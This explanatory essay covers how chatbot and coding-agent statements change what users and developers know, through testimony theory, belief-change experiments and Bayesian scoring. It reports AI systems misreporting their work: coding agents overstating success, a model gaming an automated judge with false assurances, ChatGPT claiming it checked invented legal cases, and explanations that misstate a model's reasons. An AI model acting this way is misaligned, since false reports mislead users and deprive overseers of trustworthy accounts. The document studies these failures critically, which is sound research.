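# How statements from AI systems change what users and developers know

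## What does it mean for a statement to change what someone knows?

People form beliefs from the statements of chatbots and other AI systems built on language models. A person may ask about a medicine, a law or a fault in a program, and may also read what the system writes about itself, such as which steps it took or why it preferred one answer to another. Some of these statements give the reader new knowledge, while others only make the reader more confident, change the reader's opinion or leave the reader mistaken. Philosophers have long studied the difference between knowing and merely believing, and psychologists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers now try to measure it in experiments.

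Many people already use AI chatbots for health information. In a survey of 3,488 US adults reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes and 22% for information about treatments. In a West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025, reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 46% of recent users of AI for health had asked about a medicine's side effects. Nearly all of the health users in Pew's survey found the information at least somewhat helpful. This measures their satisfaction, and users can be satisfied with a false answer until they learn that it is false.

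### Statements about the world and about the system

"This drug interacts with that one" is a statement about the world. Its truth doesn't depend on which system produced it, and a pharmacist can check it without knowing anything about AI. "I ran the tests" and "I chose this because of age" are statements about the system itself. A log of the system's actions can usually show whether it ran the tests, but it doesn't show why the system gave an answer, so researchers have to study reasons indirectly, by changing the input and watching the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that assesses two patients for heart disease whose profiles differ only in age. If the model gives different answers for the two patients, age made the difference, and an explanation that leaves age out misleads its reader.

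Statements about the system matter most when nobody watches the work. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself over many steps, then writes a report. The programmer rarely follows each step, so the report often becomes the main account of what happened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one case, a user complained about missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all the instructions for creating the tables began with one.

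That case also shows that the two kinds of statement can be hard to separate. "The tables will exist" describes a database, but the reader accepts it because of what the agent supposedly did. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 3.8% misreported the agent's actions. Agents seem to invent test runs rarely, but they often say "it works" too early. However, all 339 claims come from cases in which a user objected and the agent then acknowledged the error, so the proportions reflect what users notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, has a similar limit, since it counts only failures that programmers visibly corrected. Such data miss the false reports that nobody questions, which are the kind that leave people with false beliefs.

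People depend on different statements from an AI system depending on their role. A user asks the system for information or work, and mostly needs its statements about the world to be true. A developer builds, trains or tests the system and needs to know how it behaves, including in situations that nobody has tried yet, so its statements about itself matter more. A programmer who delegates work to a coding agent is a user here, although software researchers usually call such people developers. An evaluator judges whether a particular output is right, sometimes with little evidence except the model's own argument for it. An overseer is responsible for noticing and correcting the system's faults, and may be a user, a developer or an outside auditor. These roles overlap. The programmer with the missing tables asked for the fix, judged the report, and was apparently the only overseer.

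### Credence, belief and knowledge

Credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson (2020) gives her own credence as about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. She believes both claims but is more confident in the first. Everyday belief is coarser than credence, because a person either believes a claim, disbelieves it or withholds judgement.

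Philosophers dispute how belief relates to credence, or degree of confidence. On one view, to believe something is just to have a credence in it above some threshold. But in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a sensible person has a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose. If that were enough for belief, she should believe of each ticket that it will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, which she knows to be false. Some philosophers respond by giving up the threshold, and others deny that a person must believe everything her beliefs jointly imply.

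Knowledge requires more than either. Nobody can know a falsehood, however high their credence in it, and a true belief may still be a lucky guess. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes William, who flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but William did not know it would. An older case, from Plato, is closer to that of a chatbot. A lawyer uses clever but empty rhetoric to convince a jury of something that happens to be true. The jurors lack knowledge because what convinced them had little to do with the facts.

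The traditional definition of knowledge requires a belief to be justified, meaning held on proper grounds, as well as true. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief can meet both conditions and still not be knowledge. In one example of this type, thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to it, and find real water hidden under a rock at that spot. They had a reason to believe there was water there, and there was, but their reason had nothing to do with the real water. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance since. There is much broader agreement that a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge, and that is enough to work with in most practical cases.

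### What can follow from one question

Suppose a user takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks a chatbot whether she can add ibuprofen. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. Before asking she leans towards thinking it harmless, with a credence of 0.3 that the two drugs interact. With invented numbers, the possibilities look like this:

| Outcome | What happens | Her credence in an interaction |
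|---|---|---|
| True belief on good grounds | The answer warns her and names an entry in a drug reference; she opens the entry and finds the warning | 0.3 → 0.95 |
| True belief for a bad reason | The answer warns her; she accepts it because it sounds professional | 0.3 → 0.95 |
| False belief gained | The answer calls the combination safe, and she accepts it | 0.3 → 0.05 |
| Confidence changed, mind unchanged | The answer gives a vague warning; she still thinks the drugs are probably fine, but is less sure | 0.3 → 0.45 |
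| Nothing changed | She skims the answer and moves on | 0.3 → 0.3 |

The top two rows end at the same number, so a researcher who recorded only her credence would see the same gain in both. One way to tell them apart is to ask what she would have believed if the drugs had been harmless. (The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a condition of this form, which remains contested as a general theory.) In the first row, the reference work would have contained no warning, and she would have noticed. In the second, she would have noticed only if the chatbot had given no warning either. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* compared the model with UpToDate, a clinical reference that doctors use, on patients in intensive care. ChatGPT-5 flagged significantly more interactions but with lower specificity, meaning that it more often raised a warning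 where UpToDate had none. A user who trusts a chatbot that warns too readily will be right about warfarin and ibuprofen, but would have believed the same of many harmless pairs. According to the study, reference databases also differ in coverage and in what they count as a relevant interaction. A disagreement with one of them therefore does not settle which side is wrong, which makes it harder to mark users' beliefs as true or false.

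The fourth row, a change in confidence without a change of mind, is easy to overlook but may well be the most common kind of change. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated claims on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI response, and rated the claims again. The slider could not rest at 50%, so everyone had to lean one way. A "belief switch" meant crossing the midpoint, and a "belief shift" was the distance moved towards the AI's position, with a minus sign for movement away from it. People switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases. In 28.7% they grew surer of a view that the AI's response supported, and in 9.0% they grew less sure of a view that it opposed. Together, these changes in confidence were nearly twice as common as switches to the AI's side. Another 22.1% of ratings did not change.

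The remaining 19.3% moved away from the AI's position, but some of this apparent resistance came from misreading that position. When the researchers sorted the cases by the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell to 12.2%.

The slider would miss one kind of improvement. Suppose the user had started at 0.95 because of a superstition about mixing pills, and the chatbot's answer then led her to the reference entry. Her credence stays at 0.95, but she now has a good reason for it. By most accounts, she has gone from being right to knowing. Scoring formulas that grade a credence by its distance from the truth would show no change. To detect the improvement, a study has to ask people for their reasons or test how they use those reasons.

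### Persuasion, correction, reliance, learning and prediction

Studies of AI and belief measure several different effects, and readers often take evidence of one as evidence of another. Persuasion is movement towards a position, whether or not it is true. Correction is movement from a false belief about a particular claim to a true one. The experiment by Wu and colleagues includes both. In its fact-checking task, the AI's answer was always correct, and agreement with it rose 16.7 percentage points, from 63.3% to 80.0%, so participants became more accurate. In its opinion task, there was no correct answer and the AI's comments supported or opposed each participant's view in equal measure, yet agreement rose 15.2 points, from 50.0% to 65.2%. The experiment had no comparison group that saw no AI response, so these before-and-after figures don't isolate the AI's influence exactly. But they suggest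 that people may move towards an AI's position about as much when there is no correct answer as when the AI is correct.

Relying on a statement means acting on it. The user on warfarin may avoid ibuprofen because the chatbot advised it, without forming any firm view about the drugs. If the advice is sound, she has made a good decision but knows no more pharmacology than before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes reliance and correction from what a person can do later on their own. Its test of that later ability has three requirements. The person must work without the AI or an equivalent, since otherwise the result may reflect the tool's ability. The claims must be new, or the test may only measure memory of an earlier answer. And some time must pass, so that a short-lived effect is not mistaken for a lasting one. The user on warfarin would show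 this kind of learning if she wondered about aspirin a month later and could work out the danger, or at least knew where to look. Trattner adds that the result depends on the comparison, since practice with an AI can teach more than no practice but less than checking claims by hand.

Being able to predict an AI system is a separate kind of knowledge, about the system rather than the subject it discusses. Someone who has noticed that a chatbot warns about nearly every pair of drugs can predict its next warning and discount it without knowing any pharmacology. A system's explanations should help people predict it, but sometimes they make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal.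 When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would go straight again. In that research, other language models made the predictions; *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave a similar task to human participants as well.

### Why fluent statements can be false

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Before the model is used, developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until its predictions fit. Much of that writing is true, and predicting it well requires a lot of factual information, so many of the model's statements are true too. But training rewards matching the text and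 doesn't involve checking statements against the world. Where the writing was sparse or mistaken, the model can produce false sentences that are as fluent as true ones.

Developers then commonly train the model on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their marks, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. These ratings reflect the truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. Someone who has never heard of warfarin can see that an answer about it is clear, courteous and complete, but probably can't tell whether it is correct. If a wrong answer looks better to the rater than the right one, the training favours the wrong one. Developers also use other signals, such as whether a program passes its tests, and many chatbots now search for sources before they answer. Both practices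 make some statements depend more closely on the facts.

*The Polite Liar (2025)*, a philosophical paper, compares "The capital of France is Paris" with "Your package arrives Tuesday", said by a system with no access to tracking data. Both sound like confident reports, but only the first is supported by information. The paper attributes this to training incentives rather than an intent to deceive. It argues for this explanation without measuring it, but Yang and colleagues cite a case that fits, with an automated judge in place of human raters. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that had to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge but not its accuracy. The effect has limits, since Yang and colleagues also cite tests in which fixed, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1%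 of comparisons.

The answers that Wu and colleagues generated for their study materials contained no words such as "might" or "possibly" by default. They then used new prompts to produce a hesitant version and an emphatic version of each answer, keeping its content the same. A reader who judges such an answer by its tone is relying on something that a prompt can change even when the evidence stays the same.

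## Can a person gain knowledge from what a machine says?

Most people know who governed their country a century ago only because someone told them or they read it. Philosophers call this way of learning testimony, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the word whenever one person tells another something, in or out of court. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, compares two cases. In one, a person asks a friend who the 39th US president was, hears "Jimmy Carter", and believes it. In the other, the person asks ChatGPT, gets the same answer, and believes it.

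Suppose the user in the second story had no view beforehand, believes ChatGPT's correct answer, and doesn't check it. Most people would say that the friend's listener now knows who the 39th president was, but it is less obvious that the ChatGPT user does. Whether she does depends on what makes someone's word a source of knowledge.

### Knowing and vouching

Graham's *Transferring Knowledge* describes the standard view, which is that a speaker's knowledge somehow transfers to the hearer. On this transmission view, a hearer comes to know something by accepting a speaker's statement only if the speaker knows it. If the speaker does know it and states it sincerely, and the hearer justifiably accepts it, then the hearer comes to know it too. In *on testimony*, an interview by Marshall, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey compares this to a line of people passing buckets of water, where nobody can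 pass on a bucket she doesn't have and somebody at the start must have filled it.

On the transmission view, a friend can pass on knowledge she has, but a chatbot seems to have none to pass on. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots lack beliefs in the usual sense, and most accounts of knowledge require belief. Without beliefs, a chatbot also can't be sincere or insincere, since both require beliefs that can differ from what one says. If Magnus is right, the transmission view implies that a user can't come to know from a chatbot's statement that Carter was the 39th president, however often the chatbot gets such questions right. But this conclusion depends on whether chatbots have beliefs, and Magnus acknowledges that the answer depends partly on what belief is, which he doesn't try to settle.

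Other philosophers hold the assurance view, on which a person who tells you something makes herself answerable for its truth, and this entitles you to believe her. Richard Moran, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, calls this assurance a "guarantee". Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, point out that on this view the assurance comes from a relationship between two people and is not a piece of evidence, as a thermometer reading would be. A health professional who misses a common disease deserves reproach, but a driver whose speedometer fails has nobody to feel let down by.

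A chatbot can't be answerable in this way, so on the assurance view nobody has told the user anything. Companies that build chatbots commonly display a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, which comes close to declining to give the guarantee themselves. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on a related ground that language models are not cooperative speakers. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners. This care is a form of respect, and listeners owe respect in return, but Almotahari maintains that people owe language models no respect of this kind. Anyone who thinks that such models might have moral standing will question that last premise.

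Under the assurance view, the user cannot take the chatbot's word about Carter, but she might still come to know about Carter by treating the answer as evidence, as a doctor treats a test result.

### Learning from words

Lackey rejects the requirement that the speaker know what she passes on. In the interview with Marshall, she describes a devoutly creationist schoolteacher who doesn't believe that humans evolved. She still prepares her lessons from research on evolution and reliably tells her pupils that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils come to know this, although their teacher does not. Lackey concludes that people learn from one another's words rather than from one another's knowledge.

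Some critics reply that the chain still includes people who know, since the teacher read the work of biologists who did. On this weaker version of the transmission view, someone must have the knowledge first, but it can pass through someone who lacks it. The Carter case might fit too, because historians and journalists knew who the 39th president was, and developers trained the model on text like theirs. However, the model computes an answer from patterns in a vast body of text rather than relaying a claim from a particular source, as the teacher does, and it isn't clear that this counts as a link in the same chain.

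Lackey has a second case that the critics' reply doesn't address. A woman's brain lesions make her mistake deer for horses and also lie about what she believes she saw. The two faults combine so regularly that she always reports a deer when there is one. A neighbour who hears her report can apparently learn from it that a deer is nearby, though nobody earlier in the chain knew this. *Learning from Words* (2008), a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Lackey's book of that name, sums up her position that a person's reliability as a speaker matters, not their reliability as a believer.

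According to the review, Lackey also requires testimony to be "sensitive", meaning roughly that the speaker would not have made the statement if it had been false. The chatbot's answer about Carter probably passes this test. If Gerald Ford had won the 1976 election, books and articles would have recorded someone else as the 39th president, and a model trained on them would very likely have named that person. An answer about an obscure local official may not pass, because the training text contains almost nothing about the official and the model might produce the same plausible name whatever the facts were.

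Lackey also thinks that listeners need some positive reason to accept a report, such as experience with the speaker, the setting or the type of claim. She imagines a person who finds an alien's diary, apparently in English, and believes its first sentence, which happens to be true and reliably written. The reader has no idea whether aliens tell the truth in diaries, or whether their "diaries" are fiction, so Lackey thinks the reader should withhold belief. A user who has often found chatbots right about well-documented history does have a positive reason to accept what they say about it.

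Good reasons to trust a speaker aren't enough to justify believing what the speaker says. In another of Lackey's examples, a highly dependable friend mistakenly recommends someone as an expert on birds. This person tells the listener that albatrosses have the largest wingspan, which is true, but believes it only through wishful thinking. The listener had good reason to trust the recommendation but still isn't justified in the belief. A user whose well-informed colleague recommends an unreliable chatbot is in the same position, even if the chatbot's answer about Carter is correct.

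### Counter-closure

Lackey's cases threaten a wider family of principles, known as counter-closure principles. Philosophers commonly accept that a person who knows some premises and competently deduces a conclusion from them also knows the conclusion. Counter-closure principles run in the opposite direction. If a person knows a conclusion, and believes it solely because she inferred it from a certain premise, then she must know the premise. The version for testimony, which is the first claim of the transmission view, is that if a hearer knows something solely on a speaker's word, the speaker must know it too. This gives a quick argument that the Carter user does not gain knowledge from the chatbot's answer, since the user relies solely on that answer and the chatbot knows nothing.

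In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio argues that these principles don't prevent AI systems from producing knowledge in their users. Baggio starts with inference, using a case from the philosopher Ted Warfield. A man looks at his expensive watch, reads 2:58 p.m., and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at 7 p.m. The time is actually 2:57. He can't know his premise, because it is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

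A conclusion drawn from a false premise isn't always knowledge. Suppose a student concludes that someone in her class owns a Ford because her classmate Nogot claims to own the one he drives. He doesn't, but another classmate happens to own a Ford. Like the travellers who saw the mirage, she is right only by luck. Baggio distinguishes such cases by what the person could fall back on after discovering the error. The man with the watch would still know roughly what time it was, while the student would have no reason left to believe her conclusion. False chatbot answers can lead to either kind of case. If a chatbot wrongly dated Carter's presidency from 1976 to 1980 (it ran from January 1977 to January 1981), a user who inferred that he was in office in 1978 could still fall back on the approximate dates, much like the man with the watch.

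Baggio then compares Lackey's teacher with a hypothetical medical system, HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs but processes medical data reliably. From one patient's symptoms, scans and history, it suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder that his doctors had missed. The doctors accept the suggestion, and treatment helps him. Baggio argues that the teacher and the system play the same role, so anyone who accepts that the pupils learn from her should accept that the doctors learn from it.

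A sceptic can answer that the doctors learned from the antibody test, not from the system that recommended it. Baggio replies that they gained an initial understanding before the result came in, and would probably not have thought of the test without the system. The second point is weak, since a lucky guess could also have led them to the right test. The Carter case is less open to this objection because the user has only the answer. Reliability is also part of both of Baggio's main cases. If the argument works, it removes a general objection to learning from a source without beliefs, but it can't establish that any actual chatbot is reliable enough.

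Baggio also argues that AI can begin a chain of knowledge as well as relay one, using the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold predicted structures that biologists had long failed to work out, so even the weaker requirement, that somebody at the start of the chain knew, would not be met. But AlphaFold doesn't converse, and a biologist could accept that it produces knowledge while regarding it as an instrument.

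The principle covers only people who rely "solely" on the speaker's word. Some philosophers think people never do this, because they also rely on background beliefs about how trustworthy the speaker is. If the Carter user relies partly on her experience that chatbots answer such questions correctly, the principle doesn't apply to her, so her knowledge isn't a counterexample to it.

### The chatbot as an instrument

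People can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no beliefs and makes no promises. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Iizuka discusses, sets two conditions for a justified belief based on an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have non-arbitrary grounds for assuming so. She might have seen it work repeatedly, or heard from others that it works. The Carter user could meet both conditions without checking this answer, just as people don't usually check a kitchen thermometer before each use.

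Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so strictly speaking no instrument is reliable. Iizuka answers that someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about five to two, and a small error doesn't make that belief false. This answer works well for clocks, but a name such as "Jimmy Carter" is either right or wrong, so reliability for names has to mean how often the system gives the right one.

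A chatbot also differs from a thermometer because it outputs sentences, whose content the user can adopt. Iizuka therefore proposes to classify the user's belief by how she takes the output. She regards the chatbot as a testifier if she takes the output at face value, and as an instrument if she interprets it, as people interpret a clock. A user who interprets the output might read "Jimmy Carter" as a sign that the answer is some president of that period. The same chatbot could then be a testifier to one user and an instrument to another.

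Users can also reject some answers, and Iizuka shows with a simple model how much this could help. Let *a* be the proportion of the chatbot's answers that are true and *b* the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the proportion of her resulting beliefs that are true is:

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

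If a chatbot is right 60% of the time (*a* = 0.6) and a user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time (*b* = 0.9), about 93% of the answers she accepts are true (0.54 / 0.58). That falls to about 69% if she judges correctly only 60% of the time, and to 60%, the chatbot's own rate, if she judges no better than a coin toss. The Carter user can filter this way without looking anything up, since she would presumably have rejected "Elvis Presley". Iizuka doesn't claim that the model settles the matter. Nobody had established whether false answers from AI carry the signals people have learned to notice in each other, and a user who unconsciously treats the program as a person may apply the wrong filter.

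### Freiman's charge

Some philosophers have looked for a category for chatbots between instruments and people. Freiman and Miller use "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that resemble testimony but lack some of its essential features. Billy Wheeler counts machines as quasi-testifiers if they can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation, and then applies the ordinary condition that the hearer's belief is justified only if the machine is reliable. Iizuka doubts that ChatGPT could deceive but still thinks the reliability condition is reasonable. Álvarez and Espinosa reject the term. They think testimony makes sense only among beings whom others can hold to social norms, and that a chatbot processes information without achieving knowledge, even if its audience treats the output as testimony.

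Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the usual theories of testimony exclude machines because the theorists had humans in mind. These theories assume that a testifier must intend to testify, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can properly trust, not merely rely on. Even Lackey, whose account seems to allow for chatbots, writes that people acquire testimonial beliefs "from persons". Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who finds out that a machine is speaking keeps her grounds for believing the train times. So a theorist can deny that a machine testifies and still accept that people learn from it.

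Baggio challenges the second assumption with an analogy. A heart can pump well or badly, although nobody holds it responsible for failing. Similarly, an AI system can do well or badly at giving people accurate information without intending anything or deserving blame.

Freiman proposes a category called "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must have content that can be true or false, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and the user must experience it as similar to a human's statement. The Carter answer meets all three, but so would a fluent answer that named the wrong president. The category therefore identifies the kind of source the user has but doesn't settle when that source gives her knowledge.

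### Can the user tell that the source is reliable?

Lackey and Sosa both think the user needs some grounds for relying on the source. Magnus argues that the grounds people normally use are missing with chatbots. Companies keep many details of their systems secret, and even a user who knew everything about the algorithm and its training data couldn't estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A published accuracy figure helps little, because accuracy varies between chatbots, topics and wordings of the question, and developers keep changing the systems. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that error.

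People also trust established authorities, and Magnus denies that a chatbot can be one. Magnus counts a chatbot's output as what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for truth, because the chatbot models only text. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Readers also can't judge a chatbot's reliability by its style, since it can write like a physicist without knowing any physics.

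The charge of indifference to truth is weaker than it seems, because people learn the temperature from thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. The example of the lawyers is also less relevant now that some chatbots search for sources, which users can open. Magnus's point about variation is harder to answer. The woman who reports deer can teach her neighbour something because her two faults always offset each other. If they could stop doing so overnight, yesterday's correct reports would be a poor guide to today's. The Carter user can reduce the problem by relying only on her experience with similar questions, such as those about simple, heavily documented facts. But she has no comparable record for questions about drug interactions, and an update may make her existing record unreliable without her noticing.

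### What each position requires

| Position | The system must | The user must | Does the Carter user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Know the fact | Accept the statement justifiably | No, if chatbots have no beliefs |
| Assurance | Vouch for the answer and be answerable for it | Trust the speaker as one person trusts another | Not by being told, but perhaps by treating the answer as evidence |
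| Learning from words, extended to machines | Produce reliable statements, whatever it believes | Have a positive reason to accept them and no strong reason for doubt | Yes, if both conditions hold |
| Instrument | Be reliable in the situation | Have grounds for assuming so, from experience or from others | Yes, if both conditions hold |
| AI-testimony | Generate and deliver a claim with no other human directly involved | Experience it as similar to a human's statement | The three conditions do not decide |

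Developers can do little about the first two rows, short of building a system that has beliefs or can take responsibility. The third and fourth rows set almost the same requirements, and both parts can be tested. Developers can measure how often the system is right about a given kind of question, and whether the user's trust depends on anything related to that accuracy. Neither row requires the user to check the answer about Carter, but if she would have accepted any answer on any subject, she has no real grounds for accepting this one. Experiments are needed to find out how well actual users can tell which answers to trust.

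## How can a gain in knowledge be told from a change of opinion?

A conversation with a chatbot can change people's beliefs without making them more accurate. To tell whether people learned something, researchers need to know what they believed before and after the conversation, whether the conversation caused the difference, and which of the beliefs were true. Few studies of AI and belief establish all three.

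### The experiment, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot teaches people about drug interactions. They write 20 claims of the form "these two drugs are dangerous together", ten true and ten false, and ask several hundred people for their credence in each. A random half of the participants then discuss the claims with the chatbot. The other half talk to the same chatbot about gardening for the same length of time. Afterwards, everyone gives a credence for each claim again. With invented numbers, the average credences might look like this:

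| Claims | Drug conversation | Gardening conversation | Change caused by the drug conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.64 | +0.11 |
| False | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.63 | +0.07 |

The last column is the change in the drug group minus the change in the gardening group. Its average, 0.09, is the persuasive effect, which is how much a conversation shifts agreement on average. Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones, and it rose by 0.04, the difference between the two rows. These people learned a little, but mostly they became more willing to call any pair of drugs dangerous.

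Without the first set of credences, the researchers could still compare the groups at the end, because random assignment makes groups similar on average. But the comparison would be less precise, and they couldn't tell a person who corrected an error from one who was right all along. Random assignment matters more, because if people chose whether to discuss drugs, those who did might already know more about medicine or be more willing to change their minds.

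A before-and-after comparison with no control group is open to an error called regression to the mean. Suppose the researchers recruit only people who give some false claim a credence of 0.8 or more. Some of these people would usually answer 0.7 and happened to answer higher that day. Most of them will give a lower answer the second time, so the average falls even if nobody has talked to a chatbot. A control group recruited in the same way falls by about the same amount, so subtracting its change from the chatbot group's change removes the error.

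The control group has a conversation, rather than just waiting, partly because of demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just discussed drugs with a chatbot and sees the same questions again can easily guess that the researchers expect a change. The control group's conversation about gardening doesn't fully solve this, because it gives people less of a hint about the study's purpose than the drug conversation does. Researchers therefore also add unrelated questions to hide the purpose, or pay people for accurate answers.

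The control conversation also determines what the experiment measures. Because the control group talked about gardening, the experiment measures the effect of discussing drugs with this chatbot at all. If the control group had a balanced conversation about drugs instead, both groups would receive information about the subject, so the experiment would measure only the effect of the chatbot taking a side.

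If nobody knows whether the claims are true, the experiment can only measure changes of opinion. If all the claims are true, a chatbot that endorses everything appears to teach very well. The top row of the table, taken alone, shows a gain of 0.11. The chatbot also has to be wrong sometimes. In the fact-checking task that Wu and colleagues set, the AI was never wrong, so a participant who believed everything it wrote would have done as well as one who weighed each answer carefully.

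Researchers can use the same design to study what people know about a system. They ask people to predict a model's answers and measure how much the predictions improve after people read the model's explanations. They call this improvement the simulatability gain.

### How far should a statement move someone?

A user who hears a claim from a chatbot should usually become somewhat more confident in it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the right size for that increase. *BASIL* (2025), which presents a method for assessing sycophancy in language models, describes the rule as often considered the rational standard. The rule combines the user's prior (their credence before hearing the chatbot) with the likelihood that the chatbot would make the claim if it were true and if it were false. The result is the posterior, the credence the user should have afterwards.

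Let *p* be the prior, *h* the share of true claims that the source affirms, and *f* the share of false claims that it affirms. When the source affirms a claim, the posterior is:

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and then consults a source that affirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 such claims, 50 are true, and the source affirms 45 of those and 10 of the 50 false ones. So 45 of the 55 claims it affirms are true, and if it affirms the user's claim, the user's probability should rise to about 0.82. If it denies the claim, the probability should fall to about 0.11. A user who starts at 0.3 should rise only to about 0.66 when the source affirms the claim.

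The size of the movement depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*, which is 4.5 here. A source that affirms 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones has a ratio of 1, so its word should not change anyone's opinion. If we counted only how often it recognises true claims, it would look as good as the source in the example. A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user already thinks has the same defect, because it would have agreed whether the user was right or wrong.

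In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how far people revise their probability estimates after receiving an AI assistant's answer. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) Each of the 377 participants estimated the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21, for 160 photographs of faces. They then received the assistant's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The researchers told about half of the participants how reliable the assistant was. Its answer was "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were under.

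Given those rates, someone at 0.45 who sees "over" should rise by about 0.24, to about 0.69. Participants who started between 0.4 and 0.5 rose by only about 0.08. But people who were nearly certain moved too far. Those who started at 0.1 or below, with an average of 0.025, rose to 0.318 when the AI disagreed with them, although under Bayes' rule they should have risen to about 0.07 at most. The pattern was similar whether or not people knew the AI's rates. Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI alone was right 76.3% of the time.

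These comparisons with Bayes' rule are only approximate. The AI and the participant looked at the same photograph, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, and the exact Bayesian answer depends on how often that happened. People also typically took about four seconds to give their first answer, so an answer of 2% may have overstated how sure they were. Still, the finding that people revised too little in the middle of the scale fits with *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which people revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

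Outside the laboratory, users rarely know *h* and *f*, and Kovach and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule then gives no single correct answer. Researchers can instead ask people for their own estimates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) calculates each person's benchmark from that person's own prior and likelihoods. This tests whether people are consistent with themselves, a weaker requirement than being right about the source. Someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot never makes mistakes would pass by believing everything it says.

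### Scoring beliefs against the truth

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to judge how well someone responds to evidence, but a person who follows it perfectly can still be wrong. A user who raises their credence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.82 because a fairly reliable source affirmed it has reasoned well, even if the claim is false. To find out whether people end up closer to the truth, researchers have to compare their credences with the facts.

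The usual way to do this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the credence in each claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Being certain and right about every claim scores 0, a credence of 0.5 in every claim scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong about every claim scores 1.

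Suppose half of a set of claims are true and everyone starts with a credence of 0.6 in each. The true claims score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the false ones 0.6² = 0.36, so the mean is 0.26. If chatbot A endorses every claim and pushes all credences to 0.9, the true claims score 0.01 but the false ones score 0.81, and the mean worsens to 0.41. If chatbot B instead endorses the true claims and disputes the false ones, moving credences to 0.9 and 0.3, the true claims score 0.01 and the false ones 0.09, and the mean improves to 0.05.

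Chatbot A left people worse informed while raising average agreement by 0.30. Chatbot B taught people a great deal, but average agreement did not change because the increases and decreases cancelled out. Measuring only average agreement would therefore show a large effect for Chatbot A and none for Chatbot B.

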